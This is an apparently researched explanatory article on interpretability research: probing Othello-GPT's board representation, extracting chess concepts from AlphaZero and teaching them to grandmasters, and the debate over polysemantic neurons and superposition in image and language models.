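Even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves, so the random network serves as a baseline. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, but nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

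A nonlinear probe can be powerful enough to work out the board from simpler information. The probe's failure on the random network is some evidence against this, but interventions gave a stronger test. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised what follows such positions, so its move predictions evidently depend on something that works like a board.

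### Mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was still a puzzle, because many interpretability researchers expected networks to represent features as directions, which linear probes can read. According to Neel Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition algorithm, two researchers disagreed in advance about the explanation. Chris Olah predicted that the network had an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

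Nanda looked at individual neurons and found that some fired on every other move. One in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was. This suggested that the network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes with the labels "mine" (the colour of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty". These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes with fixed colours and 98.7 per cent for nonlinear ones.

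A two-move opening shows why the labels matter so much. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White replies with C4, which traps D4 and turns it white.

| Square | After Black's C5 (White to move) | After White's C4 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |

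The disc on C5 keeps its colour but changes from "yours" to "mine", while the disc on D4 changes colour and remains "yours". Suppose the network stores a number m for C5, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A linear probe with relative labels needs only the sign of m. A probe for fixed colours must output "black" for −1 after the first move and for +1 after the second. In a game with a white disc on C5, m is +1 after the first move and −1 after the second, and the probe must output "white" both times.

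Adding whose turn it is as an input doesn't help a linear probe tell black discs from white ones. Let m be +1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The probe computes am + bt + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c, and answers "black" if the result is positive. For a black disc, m and t are either both +1 or both −1. For a white disc, one is +1 and the other is −1. In each case, the results for the two possibilities add up to 2c. No choice of a, b and c can classify every disc correctly, because this total would have to be positive for black discs but cannot be positive for white ones. The product of m and t is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, and a nonlinear probe can compute an equivalent of it.

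This also explains the 75 per cent accuracy. Slightly under half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that found all the empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would get nearly three quarters of the board right.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new labels with a much simpler intervention. To change a disc's owner, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors per position. Edits at a single layer worked less well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers gradually build the board while several layers also use it. A researcher can therefore read the board at one layer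 but may have to edit several layers to control it.

Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board, but they had labelled the discs by colour, whereas the network represents them as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player moving. The network predicts moves for both players, and a legal move always traps "yours" between two of "mine", so relative labels let one set of rules cover both players. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as "projecting our preconceptions", and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that a model's variables need not be the ones researchers expect. The project started top-down, with a list of labels to look for. Researchers corrected the list after studying the neurons bottom-up, then tested the corrected version top-down.

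*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared the probes with a stricter baseline than a random network, a board where discs are placed as played but never flipped. This board still gets every empty square right and many of the colours. The paper concluded that the claim about a world model holds most strongly for the relative labels.

### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after each move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. At each move, it has to compute the whole board afresh from the moves so far and any partial results that earlier layers computed at previous moves. Finding the board in the activations does not show how the network computes it.

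Nanda and colleagues worked out some of the steps the network uses to track the board. The "empty" direction is nearly the opposite of what first-layer attention heads write when they copy earlier moves forward, so it effectively means "nobody has played here". Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. A separate set of directions marks the discs that the latest move flipped. But from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and more of the empty ones are legal. Editing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it may use both that record and some shortcuts to predict legal moves.

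In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued that the network consists largely of shortcuts. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in layer 1 shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only at that place on the board, and it is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Later layers correct the mistake. Across many games, the represented state of a square often changed back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are usually but not always right.

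Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a particular square legal, such as a line of "yours" that ends in "mine". For about three quarters of these patterns, they found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected a small group of patterns including that one. Removing such neurons lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. They called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

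Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. If the trees describe what these neurons do, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly lower the probability the network gives to moves that are legal because of that pattern. Outside the central squares, removing them pushed the move below 1 per cent of its original probability in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference supports the rules, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so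 other parts of the network must also contribute.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that attention layers copy each disc's colour forward from earlier moves, and found mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out the rules. Maar also disproved a theory of how the neurons determine which discs to flip. Researchers still only partly understand how the network computes flips.

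The local rules are consistent with the evidence for a board. Lin and colleagues describe how the network computes and uses the board, and most of their rules are about squares being "mine", "yours" or empty. They challenge the idea that a network with an accurate board must also have a compact, general version of the rules of Othello. Readers replied in the comments that a transformer may be unable to implement such a version. When the network computes the current board, it cannot look up the finished boards from earlier moves, because those become available only in later layers. A large collection of local rules may be close to the best that this architecture can do.

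### Testing behaviour instead of activations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's predictions fit together as they would if it had learned the game. They first showed that predicting legal moves is, alone, weak evidence that it has. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a model that picks one of the seven columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, though it has no information about the board.

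Their first test, compression, uses two different lists of moves that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a network that has learned the game should accept the same continuations for both. Their second test, distinction, uses two different boards and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal on only one of them. These continuations can be several moves long, which matters because different boards often allow the same next move.

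The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, and 0.65 and 0.27 on distinction. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a random 10 per cent of each network's moves with other legal moves, the network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of games legally, and the championship network completed 5 per cent.

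So these tests support the claim for the original Othello-GPT and count against it for the championship version. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) concludes from the championship result that a network can have near-perfect legal moves and a near-perfect board while probably relying on memorised statistics. That seems too strong, because the championship network was worse on both counts, with illegal top predictions about 5 per cent of the time and a probe error of at least 9.4 per cent. Its training set was also more than 100 times smaller, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expert play from the effect of fewer games. The result still shows that a probe can recover nine squares in ten from a network whose predictions are inconsistent across different routes to the same board.

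In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the board when it learns something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises from the board, it should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give matching labels to different boards. On scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart. The boards it failed to tell apart disproportionately had the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network generalises from the set of legal moves more than from the board.

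The paper's other results make this result harder to interpret. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures, so the scores can't simply measure whether a network has a record of the board. Othello training helped a great deal when the new task was to predict a real property of the board. For example, the trained transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. The random-label test also used only openings of up to ten moves.

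Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Othello-GPT has one if the term means an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the game. The evidence is mixed on whether the network has one in the sense that it will rely on the board whenever it learns a new task. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) makes a similar distinction about "understanding", a word the computer scientist Andrew Ng had applied to these results with qualifications. It accepts the word for using a representation within Othello, but argues that this does not extend to an ability to acquire new ones.

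### Other models and other rules

Researchers have also found board representations in other networks. According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board.

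In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. They trained transformers on one game or a mixture of two, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every game. In the mixed networks, they could edit the network's record of the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, almost as effectively as with the matching probe. This shows that the networks did not keep separate records of the board for each set of rules.

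Chawla and colleagues also made a version of ordinary Othello with scrambled symbols for the squares. In a network trained on both versions, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, the same as for random directions. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98. The best rotation also raised the similarity of random directions to 0.68, so 0.98 should be compared with 0.68 rather than 0.03. As further evidence, when they rotated the network's activations partway through an ordinary game, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version almost perfectly.

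Cao and colleagues tested how well the original Othello-GPT follows the rules over a whole game. The total probability it gives to illegal moves is low at first but reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. This is compatible with an error rate of 0.01 per cent for the top prediction, because the top prediction can be legal while many illegal moves each get a little probability. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses these distinctions. The rise in probability comes late in the game, when Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate. It is unclear whether the network fails to compute the board state at that stage or relies on shortcuts that do not need it.

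## Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Researchers could check Othello-GPT's record of the board because a simple program could work out the correct one. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and it plays all three better than any person. It is harder to check because chess players may never have named some of the patterns behind its moves, so even a long list of known chess concepts may be incomplete.

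AlphaZero is also a good test of whether networks learn human concepts only because they learn from human data, since its training included no human games. Image classifiers, by contrast, train on categories that people chose, and language models train on text that people wrote.

The system combines a neural network with a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. Like a transformer's layers, each of the network's 20 main layers adds to the output of the layer before. Each layer produces 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 16,384 activations in all. The network is trained to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, so it gradually learns some of what the search finds.

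### Probes for known concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search, working both top-down and bottom-up. For the top-down part, they took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written functions that score things like king safety, mobility and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. A program can compute all of these for any position, so they could label 100,000 positions from human games and train linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in training.

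McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines: probes on the raw input, probes on a network with random weights, and probes trained to predict random labels. Many concepts were hard to read from the input or the untrained network. They were also hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about step 32,000 of a million, after which the probes improved quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer preprint of the study, reports that from step 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer could explain more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. A second training run produced similar results.

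The probes usually stopped improving around the tenth layer. For a few concepts, including threats, the probes got worse in later layers once the network was well trained. The network may use this information in the early layers and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at any layer.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out before scoring them. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to predict the rest. The pattern came from the first combination of concept, layer and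 training step the researchers tried, so they did not pick it as the best of many.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also tests how well the concepts alone predict the network's estimate of the result. The number of pieces on each side became important first in training, and the relative values of the pieces settled close to the ones beginners learn. King safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version at step 32,000 beat the one at 16,000 because it understood the value of pieces, and that the version at 64,000 was better mainly at king safety.

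Some of AlphaZero's opening choices differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of four fully trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly favoured the other reply. A regularity in one network's opening play may therefore not hold in another.

None of these results shows that the network uses the concepts. Interventions could show this, but McGrath and colleagues explain why intervening is difficult in chess. Many concepts are entangled, so a researcher often cannot change one in the position without changing several others. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

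### Factors found without a list

For the bottom-up part, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 numbers at each square as a weighted sum of a few fixed lists of numbers, called factors. No weight or factor can be negative, so the factors can't cancel each other out. The method uses no chess knowledge. To interpret a factor, a researcher shades each square by the factor's weight there and looks at the shading in many positions.

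McGrath and colleagues fitted 720 factors, 36 for each of the 20 layers, and describe a handful they could interpret. One in the first layer marks squares up to three away that the player's pieces can reach diagonally. The short range makes sense because each step of the network's computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so longer moves take several layers to work out. A factor in the third layer seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves for the current player.

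Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of factors, that the activations at a square may no longer be about that square, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers. They regard even the interpretable factors as provisional until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

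The human concepts mostly became readable in the first ten layers, and the factorisation explained little about the later layers, where any unfamiliar ideas seem most likely to be. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien". That may be right, but lower accuracy alone does not establish it, because linear probes also did badly on Othello-GPT until researchers changed the labels.

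### From rejected moves to a direction

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and they acknowledge that this could miss concepts stored in other ways.

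Their method replaces human labels with the search's own choices. From a given position, the search explores many continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues compare this line of play with one that the search explored but rated lower. If AlphaZero preferred the first line because it brings about more of something, there may be a direction along which the activations are higher throughout that line. They look for the direction v that solves

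minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising this sum pushes most entries to zero, so the direction uses few activations. A direction of all zeros would satisfy every inequality, so in practice something has to rule it out, such as a minimum gap between the two lines.

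Suppose there are only two activations. After one move, the preferred line is higher by 2 on the first activation and lower by 1 on the second. After two moves, it is higher by 2 on the first and equal on the second. If the gap along v must be at least 1 each time, the smallest v is (0.5, 0), which ignores the second activation. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it reliably.

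Schut and colleagues add inequalities from rejected lines that branch off later. They reverse the inequalities for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. They also skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

A direction that satisfies the inequalities is weak evidence of a concept. There are thousands of activations and only a limited number of inequalities from one position, so some direction will nearly always separate the two lines of play, even if it means nothing in other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates were already known to people or applied to a single position. The evidence for real concepts therefore depends on how they filtered the candidates.

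### Filtering for novelty and teachability

The researchers first selected positions likely to involve advanced ideas. They compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move.

To choose which layers to search, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions spanned almost the same number, 728 and 730. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that the network represents and human games lack, but the count cannot show whether it is useful knowledge.

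The novelty filter applies the same idea to single candidates. It reconstructs a candidate direction from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. A candidate passes if AlphaZero's games give the smaller error however many directions are used. The filter measures novelty relative to grandmasters' games, so an idea that players understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

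For the teachability filter, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the candidate direction also separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes, trained it to imitate the final version on some of them, and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

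Students that trained on prototypes learned the concept's test positions faster than students that trained on random positions. After 50 passes over a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training. But they also did better on random positions than the students that trained on them. The prototypes may be good training examples of AlphaZero's style of play in general, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to one concept.

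The requirement that a student disagree with the final version on most prototypes removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player was given a different set of three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players tried to find the best continuation. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and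 third phases, so neither set was harder by design.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One concept illustrates what the players were learning. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, lets Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves the king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose.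 In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the position of one's pieces over the long term, but they admit that it is not obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The network represents this regularity precisely, as a direction that anyone with the network can test on a new position. But the verbal description is vague, and the players had to learn from examples.

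The results are encouraging but statistically fragile. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance. That standard error is hard to reconcile with their reported totals, which imply a value of at least about 0.32 across the 13 concepts. A simpler check is to count only whether scores rose or fell. If both were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

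The study also had no control group, since all four players received the lesson. Their scores might have risen because they got used to the format or learned to expect strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, so a player could also improve by getting better at predicting AlphaZero in general. The students that improved on random positions make this explanation more plausible.

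The study didn't compare how players did on concepts they had studied with how they did on concepts they hadn't, which would have been the most useful addition. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so the researchers could also have tested each one on another's puzzles. If scores had risen only on the concepts a player had studied, practice and a general feel for AlphaZero's style would be poor explanations for the improvement. The study suggests that studying AlphaZero's solutions to 12 to 16 puzzles can help world-class players find more of its moves in new positions, but it doesn't show that the four grandmasters learned the particular concepts the method had extracted.

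A pattern would be easier to check independently if the network produced it as a formula. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026), a course for string theorists, describes a type of network designed for this purpose, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each connection learns its own function of a single number. Researchers can plot these functions and often replace them with familiar expressions, which turns the network into an equation. Halverson presents this as a way to generate conjectures that mathematicians can then try to prove or refute without referring to the network.

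## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for directions rather than for single neurons with a clear meaning. By then most interpretability researchers worked this way, because they believed that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Two examples from one image classifier did much to establish that belief. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had presented them argued that both had been misread.

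The classifier is InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what they had learned from thousands of hours of studying single neurons. They collected the photographs that made a neuron fire most, and used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible.

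Most neurons turned out to have a simple explanation, though not always one the researchers would have guessed. Some respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These confused the researchers until they realised that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Neuron 4e:55 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responded to each of these separately, because the visualisations contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They used the term "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons make a network much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

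The second example was a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, although Olah and colleagues had expected to find another car detector there. Because the network had a clean car neuron before it mixed the car signal with others, the mixing did not look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

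Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. The later dispute is mostly about the explanation.

### Two features in one dimension

Nobody has a complete list of InceptionV1's features, so it is hard to check whether it stores more of them than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Each input to their small networks is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with a value of zero, with probability S. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

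h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest. It does the same with the ReLU if every feature is always present. But as features become rarer, the network with the ReLU starts to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

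The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that the network stores only the difference x₁ − x₂. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, the stored number is 0.8. The first output is then 0.8 and the second is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, so both are right. If only the second feature is present, at 0.5, the stored number is −0.5 and both outputs are right again. But if both features are present at these values, the stored number is 0.3, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

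The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the second. The table compares the average loss of the two strategies when both features are equally important.

| How often each feature is present | Loss when storing one | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10 per cent of the time | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1 per cent of the time | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

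If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, both appear together in only one of every 10,000, and sharing the dimension causes about a hundredth as much error as ignoring a feature. Sharing is the better strategy whenever each feature is present less than about 57 per cent of the time. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between such strategies as the features become rarer.

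In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they found opposite pairs like this one across a wide range of feature rarity. At other levels of rarity, the directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. They suspected that some of this neatness was specific to the toy model, and said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

A large network would have much more room for features to share neurons. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If real networks use this extra room, which features share a neuron is nearly arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Many turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them.

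### A second look at the image network

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote "Zoom In" and now works at the AI company Goodfire, no longer believes either example. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that the networks were legible all along and that researchers misread them.

雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how Cammarata reinterpreted 4e:55. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from fireboats also excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its output. He blames the original mistake on feature visualisation. The training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the optimised images. His team constrained the optimisation to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron,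 and looked at what lowered its output most.

The two interpretations predict different responses to simple pictures. Olah and colleagues tested the same network's curve detectors on artificial drawings and also wrote weights by hand that did the detectors' job. But they based their case against a shared feature in 4e:55 on the visualisations. The V-shape interpretation needs the same kind of thorough testing as the curve detectors, with plain drawings of Vs and with pictures of cats and cars that show no V. It also has to account for the cat legs.

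Cammarata's team also traced the car circuit and ablated parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which can be dogs or cars. The car signal continues from these neurons to both car and dog detectors. If the network were using superposition, later neurons would have to recover "car" from that particular combination of neurons, and Cammarata says that none do. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

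Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. A small version might have a single neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

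The new network is evidence against the idea that a network of this size must mix unrelated concepts because it has too few neurons, though it cannot show what 4e:55 was doing in the old network. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture without the improvements, its deep layers were messy again, so the architecture matters.

In a more extreme test, which 雷峰网 describes, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were all interpretable but responded to broader features. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because curves appear in almost every photograph and the toy models predict superposition only for rare features. The small networks with a single car neuron are a better test, because most photographs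 contain no car.

Cammarata offers another explanation for most apparent polysemanticity, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends its responses to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

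He applied the same approach to the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. In preliminary audits, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed, so the two figures do not show how much of the gain came from better tools.

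### Strong activations in a language model

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested the claim about language models more systematically, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to separate groups called experts, and a component called the router selects a few experts for each token. One more group, the shared expert, is used for every token.

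Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of the activations the model needs. The experts selected in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations, set the other 92.2 per cent to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2 nats, for example, the model would typically give the actual next token about 6 per cent less probability than before.

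Different neurons are strong at each token, so this does not mean that 92 per cent of the neurons are superfluous. The loss is an average, so a small rise can hide large errors on a few tokens. The result is also compatible with superposition, which works best when few features are present at once.

For the second test, they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases in which the neuron worked in a similar way. Most neurons had either one role or a main role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second role involving tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

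The third test used AI agents' written descriptions of the neurons. A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was random text, which is an easy comparison for a specific neuron. A judge that knows only that a neuron fires for Colorado can reject almost any random passage, even if the neuron also fires for Utah. So a high score shows that a description is roughly right, but not that it covers exactly what the neuron fires for.

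A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token. Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons and measured how much of the resulting damage the simulated activations could repair. For strong activations, the simulations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also helped to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions generalise, since the passages were not among the examples the agents had to explain.

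Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions also worked best for these activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had made a case for neurons before Goodfire did, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

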